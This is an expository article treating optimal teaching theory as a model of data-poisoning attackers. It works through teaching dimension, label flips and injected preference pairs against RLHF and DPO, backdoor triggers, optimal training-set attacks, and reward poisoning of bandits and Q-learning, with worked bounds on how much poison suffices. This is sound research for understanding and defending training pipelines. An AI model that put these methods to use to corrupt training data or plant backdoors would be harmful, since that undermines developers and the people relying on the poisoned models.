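# Optimal teaching theory as a model of attackers who poison preference and demonstration data

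## Teaching sets, demonstrations, preferences and poisoned data

Optimal teaching theory, also called machine teaching, studies how to choose training examples so that a known learning algorithm learns a model the teacher chose in advance. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, described it as an inverse problem to machine learning because it starts with a model and searches for data that will produce it, rather than searching for a model that fits existing data.

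A tutor who understands how pupils generalise can use optimal teaching theory to pick exercises, and an attacker can use it to pick data that corrupts a model. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model serves an attacker, and doing this well is a teaching problem. *Optimal Teaching for Online Perceptrons* (Zhang, Ohannessian and colleagues, 2016) treats a teacher designing a good lecture and a hacker drafting a poisonous input for the chatbot Tay as facing the same mathematical task. The connection matters for language models because developers train them partly on examples of good behaviour and on judgements about which of two answers is better, and much of that material comes from people the developer does not know.

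### A threshold between 0 and 1

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show how much a teacher can reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers below an unknown threshold are labeled negative, and the rest are labeled positive. The learner must locate the threshold to within 0.01. The only assumption about the learner is that it is consistent, meaning its threshold classifies all its training examples correctly.

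If n examples arrive at random, the typical gap between neighbours is about 1/n, and the threshold could lie anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. Shrinking that gap to 0.01 takes on the order of 100 examples. A learner that can ask for labels needs seven queries to get below 0.01, because it can use binary search, which halves the interval with each query.

A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples, 0.295 labelled negative and 0.305 labelled positive, because every consistent learner must then put the threshold between them. If the required precision tightens to 0.0001, a learner given random data needs about 10,000 examples and the querying learner needs 14, but the teacher still needs two. This toy problem has one parameter, no noise and no competing data, so the number two does not carry over to real systems. Even there,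 though, the amount of data needed to learn something is a poor guide to the amount needed to steer a learner to it.

### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

A teaching set is a set of examples that a teacher chooses so that a given learner ends up with a target model. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest such set. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, reached the idea independently around 1990. Their papers appeared in journals in 1991 and 1995, respectively.

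Goldman and Kearns work with concepts, which are rules that label every possible input positive or negative, and with a concept class C, the set of rules that the learner considers. A list of labelled examples teaches the concept c if c is the only rule in C that agrees with all of them. They then define the teaching dimension of the whole class by its hardest member:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest list that teaches c).

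Their definition requires the list to work on every consistent learner. Without that condition, the teacher and learner could cheat by numbering the rules in advance and agreeing that showing the fifth input means "rule five", whatever its label. Every class would then have a teaching dimension of one.

The number of examples needed to teach a target depends on its rivals. Suppose a class has one rule that accepts all N possible inputs and N further rules that each reject a different input. The teacher must show all N inputs to teach "accept everything", because each example rules out only one rival, but can teach any of the other rules by showing just the input it rejects. Goldman and Kearns use this class to separate the teaching dimension from the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples learning requires. The class has a Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension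 of 1, the lowest value that allows any real learning, but the largest teaching dimension possible for a class of its size. They also construct a class whose teaching dimension is smaller than its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. An attacker can therefore need many more examples to teach one target than another, even when the same learner can learn both.

Finding the smallest teaching set is a set-cover problem, because each example eliminates some rival rules and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Shinohara and Miyano proved that deciding whether a teaching set of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known. They also showed that a greedy algorithm finds a set that exceeds the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. An attacker who can insert a few extra examples does not need the smallest set.

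Later work gives the teacher more knowledge than this. Goldman and Kearns do not assume that the teacher knows the learner's algorithm; Zhu and colleagues usually do, and an example of theirs shows what the knowledge is worth. A learner fits a line y = wx through the origin. If it uses ordinary least squares, any single point on the target line (other than the origin) teaches the line. If it uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty λw² for steep slopes, one example (x, y) produces the slope

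w = xy / (x² + λ).

Suppose the target slope and λ are both 1. The truthful example (1, 1) yields a slope of 1/2, while (1, 2) yields the target slope of 1, although 2 is the wrong label for that input. Even a well-meaning teacher may therefore have to supply a false label, so Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, whose labels must agree with the target, from a lying one. The teacher can also miss the target by being wrong about λ. If λ is really 2, the example (1, 2) yields a slope of 2/3.

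Zhang and colleagues measured the value of such knowledge for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier that adjusts its weights only when it makes a mistake. A teacher who knows the starting weights and the step size needs one example to teach the target exactly. A teacher who knows only a bound on the size of the starting weights, but can see after each example whether the perceptron updated, needs three examples to get within any chosen tolerance of the target. Both results use truthful labels. However, the three examples grow enormously in magnitude as the tolerance shrinks, so a filter for unusual inputs would presumably catch them even though there are so few.

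### Demonstrations

A demonstration consists of a situation and the action an expert took in it. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a written answer. The learner tries to learn a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations. It treats the demonstrations as ordinary labelled data and makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by adjusting the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(action | situation) over the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning is essentially the same procedure applied to a language model that has already trained on a large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began this way when they built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.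 They hired 40 contractors for the labelling, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some by users of OpenAI's service. They accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user, which happens to limit what a single malicious user could contribute.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner first infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice, then computes a policy that scores well on that reward. In the classic setting, the expert does the task without intending to teach. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone could instead generate the best set of demonstrations for teaching the learner, which turns the problem into machine teaching.

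In behaviour cloning, a false demonstration raises the probability of one action, mainly in situations resembling the one shown. In inverse reinforcement learning, it shifts the inferred reward, which can change what the policy does in situations that no demonstration covered.

### Preferences and the reference policy

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so developers also collect preferences. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks one as preferred. To learn from such marks, an algorithm needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward r and that

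P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The model therefore expects annotators to pick the worse response now and then. This builds in a form of the honest-teacher assumption, the premise that whoever supplies the data is trying to help or, at worst, errs at random. A deliberately reversed mark looks exactly like an honest slip.

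*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the sequence of steps in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these marks.

1. Supervised fine-tuning produces a starting model, which also becomes the reference policy π_ref.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses from this model. A reward model r then learns to predict their choices by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the data, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.
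3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise its average reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_ref, a measure of how far the two policies' probabilities differ.

For InstructGPT, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and the reinforcement learning used another 31,000, for which humans supplied no labels.

The penalty in the third step is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it trained on, and because a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. It also constrains an attacker. The best policy under the penalised objective has a closed form:

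π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer a probability of 0.1 and the attacker's favoured answer 0.001. For the trained policy to make them equally likely, the favoured answer's reward must be higher by β ln 100, or about 4.6β. The false preferences must create a larger reward gap if β is larger or if the favoured answer is less probable under the reference policy.

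Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula and removes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for r, which gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, that term cancels, and the policy can train directly on the comparisons by minimising the average of

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ).

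Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to their labels. All pairs count equally at the start because π and π_ref are the same. Once honest pairs have moved the policy, a reversed pair that contradicts them gets extra weight only because the policy now ranks its responses the other way. In RLHF, such a pair affects the policy only through the reward model, which also scores many responses that nobody compared.

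### Flips, injections, backdoors and threat models

A label flip reverses which of two existing responses is marked as preferred. Injection adds new examples, such as a demonstration or a prompt with two responses and a preference label. If no response in the dataset resembles the behaviour the attacker wants, flipping labels cannot introduce that behaviour directly. Injection can introduce it, but it adds new text that someone might read.

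A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. An attacker can plant one by flipping labels or injecting examples, and the model may still pass ordinary tests because they lack the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that among published attacks only backdoors require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. This fits image classifiers, where someone must place the trigger in the picture, better than it fits language models. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) include attacks that poison all examples on a certain subject, such as politics, in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Ordinary users then activate the behaviour by raising the subject, so the attacker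 need not alter their prompts.

Fendley and colleagues also separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. They found that some researchers use "stealthy" to mean that poisoned examples are hard to detect, while others use it to mean that there are few of them. A claim about an attack is hard to interpret without an explicit threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants.

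Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers into three grades by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the system, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Attackers also differ in whether they can change labels, inputs or both, and in how much of the dataset they can change. In a clean-label attack, for instance, the attacker supplies inputs but someone else labels them correctly. The attacker's goal may be to ruin the model generally, to change its output on a few chosen inputs, to plant a backdoor or to install an entire target policy.

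*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) specifies its attacker unusually completely. The attacker knows the environment, the learner, the reference policy and the existing data, and can add preference pairs but not alter old ones. It aims to bring the trained policy within a distance ε of a target policy by adding as few pairs as possible. The paper also assumes that the attacker can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired way in the model's feature space. No annotator on a crowdwork platform has powers like these. The strong assumptions are still useful because if an attacker with full knowledge needs at least n pairs, a less informed attacker with the same means of tampering also needs at least n.

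### The shared optimisation problem

Write A for the learning algorithm and A(D) for the model it produces from a dataset D. In the general form that Zhu and colleagues give, the teacher chooses D to minimise

Risk(A(D)) + η · Cost(D).

Risk measures how far the resulting model is from what the teacher wants, Cost is the number of examples or some other measure of effort, and η sets the trade-off between them. The problem has two levels because evaluating any candidate D requires first solving the learner's training problem. One constrained version minimizes Cost while keeping Risk below a limit. The teaching dimension is the special case of this version in which Cost is the number of examples and the learner must identify the target exactly. The other constrained version minimizes Risk while keeping Cost within a limit, which is the natural version for an attacker who controls, say, fifty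 examples.

For poisoning, Zhu and colleagues start from an existing dataset D₀ and let the attacker choose a change δ to minimise

‖A(D₀ + δ) − θ‖ + η‖δ‖,

where θ is the attacker's target model. The second term now stands for the risk of detection, since large changes are easier to notice. Mei and Zhu, in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, had turned this idea into a formal attack problem in 2015. Nothing in the mathematics marks the teacher as hostile. A tutor may also have to work with material that is already there and to change little of it. What makes the problem an attack is that θ belongs to someone other than the learner's owner.

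In the threshold example, the true threshold is 0.3 and an attacker wants the learner to output 0.7. If the attacker supplies the whole training set, two examples are enough, 0.695 labelled negative and 0.705 labelled positive. The tutor uses the same construction around the true threshold. The label on 0.695 is false, and the attacker needs at least one false label because truthful examples never rule out the true threshold. With only truthful examples, the attacker could leave a consistent learner uncertain but could not force it to output 0.7.

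If the dataset already contains one truthful example, 0.5 labelled positive, no threshold fits all three points. The outcome then depends on how the learner weighs one error against another, so the attacker has to know that rule and may have to outnumber the honest examples. Nika and colleagues therefore analyse separately an attacker who writes the entire preference dataset and one who can only add to an existing dataset.

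## Proofs: the optimal training-set attack as a teaching problem

Mei and Zhu write the poisoning problem from the previous section with the learner's own training as an explicit constraint. If R(θ) is the attacker's risk for a learned model θ, and E(D, D₀) is the effort of changing the original dataset D₀ into D, the best attack solves

minimise R(θ) + E(D, D₀) over the datasets D that the attacker can produce,
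subject to θ being a minimiser of L(D, θ),

where L is the learner's own training objective. Hard limits on the attacker, such as a ban on touching labels or a cap on the number of altered examples, restrict which datasets D count as available. Risk need not be a distance from a target model. It can also be a strict requirement, with infinite risk for any model that lacks the property the attacker wants.

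### Replacing the learner with an equation

The constraint makes this problem hard. Two-level optimization problems are NP-hard in general, and even finding a good direction of change by trial and error takes a lot of computation. With 1,600 examples and 11 adjustable features each, nudging every number once would take 17,600 training runs.

Mei and Zhu avoid this when the learner's objective is convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, so that any point where its slope is zero is a lowest point. For a smooth convex objective without constraints, "θ is the best model for D" then says exactly the same as the equation

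∇L(D, θ) = 0,

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ. If the learner also has constraints on θ, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions take the place of this equation. They add terms for the constraints that hold the solution back. Either way, the inner optimisation problem becomes a set of equations and inequalities, and the attacker has a single-level problem to solve.

The equation also tells the attacker how the model responds to a small change in the data, by a result called the implicit function theorem:

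dθ/dD = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂D.

For the ridge regression with a single example (x, y) from the previous section, setting the gradient to zero gives x(wx − y) + λw = 0, and the formula gives dw/dy = x/(x² + λ). With x and λ both equal to 1, raising the label by 1 raises the slope by 1/2, which is why changing the label from 1 to 2 moved the slope from 1/2 to 1.

The full procedure repeatedly computes how the attacker's objective changes with the data, moves the data slightly in the direction that lowers the objective (and back into the permitted set if it has left), and retrains the model. This requires a convex learner, an invertible matrix of second derivatives, and data that can vary continuously. The reduced problem may still have several local optima. Mei and Zhu report a convexity proof for their attack on support vector machines and an exact formula for their attack on linear regression.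 They give neither for logistic regression, so "optimal" there may mean only that the search found no better attack nearby.

Label flips violate the requirement of continuous data, because a label has no value halfway between positive and negative. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) treats them separately. Each flip uses some of the attacker's budget and has a gain, which is how much better the target model fits the example after the flip. Choosing the best flips within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm achieves at least 39% of the largest possible total gain. In this simplified version, the attacker no longer predicts what the learner will do. Some other model may fit the flipped data even better than the target does, so the algorithm guarantees a share of the gain but not that the learner will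 arrive at the target.

### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tested the continuous version on three small datasets. The first held 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for good or poor quality. The learner was a support vector machine, a classifier trained to find a boundary with a wide margin, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. The attacker could change measurements but not labels, and wanted to make it look as if only alcohol affected quality. Mei and Zhu created the target model by training a second classifier on labels that depended on alcohol alone.

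The optimised attack reached the target with an effort of 370, mostly by changing the alcohol values. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model incurred no penalty, needed 515.

The second experiment trained a logistic regression spam filter on 4,601 emails with 57 features each, mostly word frequencies. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from every email would achieve this with an effort of 390, while the optimised attack needed 232. The optimised attack lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

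The savings of 28% and 41% show that an attacker benefits from knowing the learner. But both experiments let the attacker edit every example in the dataset, which few real attackers can do, so they don't establish that a small attack is enough.

The third dataset recorded how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through the 101 points slopes down by about 0.1 days per year, which reflects a warming trend. The attacker could alter the day counts and wanted to remove the downward slope. Mei and Zhu solved for the attack twice, measuring effort first by the sum of squared changes and then by the sum of absolute changes. Both attacks flattened the line, but they produced very different data.

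### How the measure of effort shapes the poison

Three points are enough to see why. Let x = (−3, 1, 2) and y = (3, −1, −2). The x values average zero, so the least-squares slope is

Σxy / Σx² = −14/14 = −1.

If the attacker adds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ to the three y values, the slope rises by (−3δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃)/14. Bringing it to 0 therefore requires

−3δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃ = 14.

With squared effort, the first small change to any point adds almost no effort, and each further change adds more. The solution with the least total effort therefore changes each point in proportion to its influence on the slope, δ = (−3, 1, 2), which turns every y value into 0. With absolute effort, a unit of change adds the same effort at every point, so the attacker changes only the first point, which has the most influence on the slope. That point must change by −14/3, or about −4.67.

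| | Spread change (−3, 1, 2) | Single change (−14/3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared effort | 14 | 21.8 |
| Absolute effort | 6 | 4.67 |
| New y values | 0, 0, 0 | −1.67, −1, −2 |

By the same arithmetic, if the lake's slope is exactly −0.1, an attacker using the squared measure shifts each year's count by a tenth of a day for every year between it and 1950, so no count moves by more than five days. An attacker using the absolute measure adds about 172 days to the count for 2000 and leaves the other hundred counts unchanged. Anyone who looks at the second dataset should notice the change, whereas changes of up to five days probably look like ordinary differences between winters.

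Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts could use such calculations to decide which data to inspect, starting with extreme items. This works only if the analyst guesses the attacker's measure of effort correctly. Even a concentrated attack can be hard to spot in a small dataset. In the three-point example, the altered point lies 0.11 from the new fitted line, while the two unaltered points lie 0.56 and 0.44 from it, so a search for points far from the line would pick out the unaltered ones.

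Researchers still pose regression poisoning this way. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) gives the attacker a fixed budget for perturbing the responses of real data points, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) has the attacker pursue several objectives at once.

### Fifteen copies of one example

An attacker who writes the whole training set needs some minimum number of examples to teach the learner the target model. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2016) finds this number for learners that choose a single model by optimisation, a case the classical theory of consistent learners did not cover. Its result for logistic regression is the most relevant here because preference learning under the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between two responses.

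The learner, in the version without an intercept, minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·θ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and the second term penalises large weights. Suppose the attacker supplies n identical copies of an example x with label 1 and wants the learner to end up at θ\*. Setting the gradient to zero at θ\* gives

n · x / (1 + exp(x·θ\*)) = λθ\*.

So x must point in the same direction as θ\*. Multiplying both sides by θ\* and writing t for x·θ\* turns this into an equation between numbers:

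n · t/(1 + eᵗ) = λ‖θ\*‖².

The quantity t/(1 + eᵗ) measures how strongly one example pushes the weights towards the target, and it has a ceiling. If t is small, the example is too short to push hard. If t is large, the model at θ\* already classifies the example with confidence, so the example has little effect on training. The maximum lies where (t − 1)eᵗ = 1, at t ≈ 1.2785, and its value is about 0.2785. Therefore

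n ≥ λ‖θ\*‖² / 0.2785.

With λ = 1 and a target of norm 2, the right-hand side is 4/0.2785 ≈ 14.4, so the attacker needs 15 copies. An example of length about 0.49 in the direction of the target then satisfies the equation exactly. Because of the penalty term, the target is the learner's only minimiser.

Varying the examples would not reduce the number needed. For any dataset, multiplying by θ\* as before gives a sum of terms tᵢ/(1 + exp(tᵢ)), where tᵢ = yᵢ xᵢ·θ\*, and this sum must again equal λ‖θ\*‖². No term exceeds 0.2785, so at least λ‖θ\*‖²/0.2785 examples are needed, which means at least 15 when λ‖θ\*‖² = 4. The construction achieves this lower bound, rounded up to a whole number, so the bound is exactly the teaching dimension.

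In this formula, the number of examples depends on the target's norm but not on the number of features. Doubling the norm from 2 to 4 raises the count from 15 to 58. The count also depends on the learner. Liu and Zhu show that, for the same λ and target, a support vector machine needs four examples and ridge regression needs one. In ridge regression, the teacher can make a label arbitrarily extreme, so a single example can have unlimited influence.

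An attacker who cares only about which label the model predicts, not about its confidence, can aim for a shorter version of θ\*, because every positive multiple of θ\* gives the same decision boundary. If the shorter version's norm is below about 0.53 (again with λ = 1), one example is enough. So an attacker who only wants one response to beat another may need far less data than one who wants it to win by a set margin.

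The count also depends on whether the learner sums or averages the losses. Liu and Zhu sum them over all examples, so with enough extra copies the losses outweigh the penalty. If the learner averages them and keeps λ fixed, n cancels out of the equation. The target in the example is then unreachable with any number of training examples, because 4 is greater than 0.2785.

### Competing with honest data

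Most attackers have to add their examples to data that others supplied. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this case and met the same constant. At the attacker's target, the honest examples push the weights in some direction, and the poisoned examples must cancel that push. For logistic regression without a penalty, the ratio of poisoned to honest examples must reach at least

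⟨θ\*, g⟩ / 0.2785,

where g is the average gradient of the loss on the honest data, evaluated at θ\*. Below this ratio, no choice of poisoned examples makes the target a solution.

Suppose the target model assigns a probability of 88% to the wrong label on every honest example (t = −2). By the formula, the attacker needs 6.3 poisoned examples for each honest one. If the target makes the same mistakes but assigns only 52.5% to the wrong label (t = −0.1), the attacker needs about 0.19. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because one poisoned point with extreme values can cancel the effect of the honest data, however large.

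An attacker with too little poisoned data to reach a target model can still do serious damage, because the threshold applies only to reaching that particular model. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression classified handwritten digits with 92% accuracy, and the chosen target required an estimated 1.15 poisoned examples per honest one. Adding 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, and adding 10% lowered it by 64.

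### Which premises fail for neural networks

These results assume that the attacker knows the learner and can choose examples freely, and that the learner finds the exact minimum of a convex objective. When the learner is a neural network, the objective is not convex, training does not find its exact minimum, and the attacker has only partial knowledge of the learner and limited freedom to choose examples.

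Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm a strong assumption. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, made a similar point about knowing the training data, and suggested that a real attacker could substitute other data from the same source. An attack based on a wrong guess about the learner is weaker but may still work. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images to attack an image classifier that they had modified to make the calculation easier. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. When they trained the standard version of the classifier on the same poisoned images, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

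The attacker's freedom to choose examples matters at least as much. Lu and colleagues reported that poisoning 3% of the data lowered an image classifier's accuracy by about 14 points. Engstrom and colleagues tested the same method with 2.5% poison but required every poisoned image to have valid pixel values, and accuracy fell by less than one point. They attribute the difference to this requirement.

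Text is more restrictive still, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. *Winter Soldier* (2025) studies poisoning of the text on which language models first train, and finds that searching directly over token sequences is intractable. It instead optimises a probability for each possible token, then samples text from the result. The sampled text may work less well than the continuous solution.

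A proof that an attacker needs at least 15 examples still holds when the attacker has limited knowledge or restricted choices, because these limits only make the attack harder. But the proof depends on convexity, and a neural network's objective is not convex. It has many points with zero gradient, and the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one training approaches. Lu and colleagues can therefore show only that their threshold is necessary for the gradient to vanish at the target, and passing it does not guarantee that training will reach the target.

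Attackers can work around this, but without any guarantee. The formula for dθ/dD still produces numbers for a neural network, but Engstrom and colleagues note that approximations based on it lose their guarantees of correctness. They instead treat training as a long chain of small updates and differentiate through the whole chain. The resulting gradients were often infinite for standard training procedures, so they had to modify the network. Their method finds strong attacks but cannot prove that a smaller attack would fail.

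The assumption of exact optimisation fails because developers usually stop training after a fixed number of passes through the data, at a point where the gradient is not zero. Both the count of 15 and the threshold for mixed data come from setting that gradient to zero. Training that stops early can reach the attacker's target without meeting this condition, so the attacker may need less poison than the formulas require.

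## Proofs: attackers who watch the learner and adapt

Because training proceeds in small steps, a teacher who sees the model after each step can choose the next example to suit. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, analysed a learner that uses stochastic gradient descent. After each example, this learner changes its weights w to

w − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the loss on that example and η is the step size. The teacher now wants to minimise the number of steps until w lies within a distance ε of the target w\*, not the size of a training set.

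### Choosing each example in view of the last

One step changes the squared distance to the target by

η²‖g‖² − 2η g·(w − w\*).

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example, because it is large when the current model handles the example badly. They call g·(w − w\*) its usefulness, because it measures how well the resulting step points towards the target. The teacher picks the example that makes the whole expression as negative as possible. It tends to pick easy examples at first and harder ones once the model is near the target.

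A teacher who can construct any example up to a certain length can place it along the line between the learner's weights w and the target w\*, so each step moves the weights straight towards the target and shrinks the distance by at least a constant factor. If the distance halves each time, getting from 1 to a thousandth takes 10 steps, and getting to a millionth takes 20. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the target grows like log(1/ε). With random examples it grows like 1/ε, according to *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018), so going from a thousandth to a millionth takes about a thousand times as many examples. Liu and colleagues prove the logarithmic rate for several common losses, including the logistic loss, provided the steps do not overshoot. A teacher limited to a fixed pool of examples keeps this rate if it can rescale them and they cover enough directions.

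The teacher does not always need to see the learner's weights. On handwritten digits, a teacher that saw only the learner's outputs, and used them to train an imitation of the learner, taught nearly as fast as one that saw the weights. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) proves that a teacher who can query the learner usually keeps the logarithmic rate, even counting the queries. The exception is a teacher restricted to a pool of examples and facing a learner whose outputs do not uniquely determine its internal scores.

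A teacher who controls only the labels can also achieve the fast rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, where inputs are drawn at random and the teacher makes up the labels. An annotator who receives prompts from a developer is in a similar position, but has only two labels to choose from when comparing two responses.

### Teaching as a control problem

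The example that brings the learner closest to the target now may leave it badly placed for later steps. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) therefore treats teaching like steering a vehicle. The learner's weights are the vehicle's position, the examples are the controls, and the aim is to reach the target as early as possible.

They tested this on a least-squares learner with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and limits on the size of inputs and labels. To move the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a greedy teacher needed 219 steps and the optimised sequence needed 151. To move them from (0, 8) to (16, 0), the greedy teacher needed 10,581 steps and the optimised sequence needed 346. The greedy teacher made fast progress at first, but then reached a point where every permitted example moved the weights only slightly in the required direction.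 Estimates based on a greedy attack can therefore greatly overstate how many steps an attacker needs.

Lessard and colleagues also prove, for a continuous-time version of this learner, that some optimal path lies in a two-dimensional plane, no matter how many weights the model has. This makes the path much easier to compute. But small numerical errors accumulate when a teacher follows a precomputed sequence, so the teacher still has to watch the learner and correct its course.

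### Why a little effort controls a bandit

Many systems learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a random reward for that arm only. For example, a news site might choose which article to show and count clicks as rewards. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. Over T rounds, the regret of a good algorithm grows only like log T, which means it chooses inferior arms only about log T times.

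*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees each of the learner's choices and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to make the learner almost always choose an inferior target arm.

Suppose the attacker lowers the rewards of all other arms until the target looks best, and leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. The learner then faces a problem in which the target is the best arm, so it chooses the others only about log T times. The attacker needs to act only those times, so the total effort grows like log T. Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the attacker would then have to act in almost every round.

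One of their simulations had two arms and a learner that explored at random with probability 1/t in round t. Such a learner explores about 10 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 14 times in the first million, and only half of these explorations try the arm that the attacker wants to suppress. The learner chose the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without an attack.

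The attacker does not need to know the true average rewards. In Jun and colleagues' method, whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward until that arm's observed average falls below the target's by a safety margin for sampling error. For the learner in this simulation, the total effort is at most on the order of

(sum of the gaps between the other arms and the target) · log T,

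plus a smaller term for noise. However, the proof lets the attacker change a reward by any amount, and in some of the simulations the first few changes were large. A system that accepts only a thumbs up or a thumbs down would not allow this.

### Budgets that are too small and budgets that are enough

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) cap each change at a budget Δ. They also study a harder problem, in which the learner's actions affect which state (situation) it meets next. Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally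 takes a random one.

An attacker who adds Δ to every reward eventually raises every value in the table by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can push any value further than this from its true level in the long run. In each state, compare the true value of the best action with that of the attacker's preferred action, and let G be the largest gap over all states. At most, the attacker can raise one value and lower the other by Δ/(1 − γ) each, so the attack must fail if

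Δ < (1 − γ)G/2.

They also construct an attack that is certain to succeed if

Δ > (1 + γ)G/2.

The theorems do not determine what happens between the two thresholds. The upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, or 19 times when γ = 0.9, so this range is wide for learners that give weight to the distant future.

The running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move loses 0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to move left, into the wall, from the leftmost state. With γ = 0.9, G is about 0.139, which gives thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132. In simulations, attacks succeeded with a budget of 0.1, so the upper threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

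### Leading the learner to the right place

The attack behind the upper threshold is fixed, meaning each change depends only on the current state and action. An adaptive attacker also looks at the learner's table. In the five-state example, the fixed attack with a budget of 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps to install the target policy, while an adaptive attack with a budget of 1 needed about 30. The larger budget explains part of this difference, but Zhang and colleagues also compared both kinds of attack at the same budget of 2, on rows of 3 to 12 states. As the row got longer, the time needed grew roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones. At a budget of 0.1, adapting brought no advantage.

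The fixed attack is slow because the learner has to visit the leftmost state before the attacker can teach it anything there. The learner starts near the goal, and the target policy sends it right from every state except the leftmost, so it gets there only through a run of random moves to the left. If each step goes left with probability 0.05, every additional state multiplies the expected wait by about 19. An adaptive attacker first rewards moves to the left until the learner reaches the leftmost state. It then teaches the move into the wall, followed by the remaining states on the way back.

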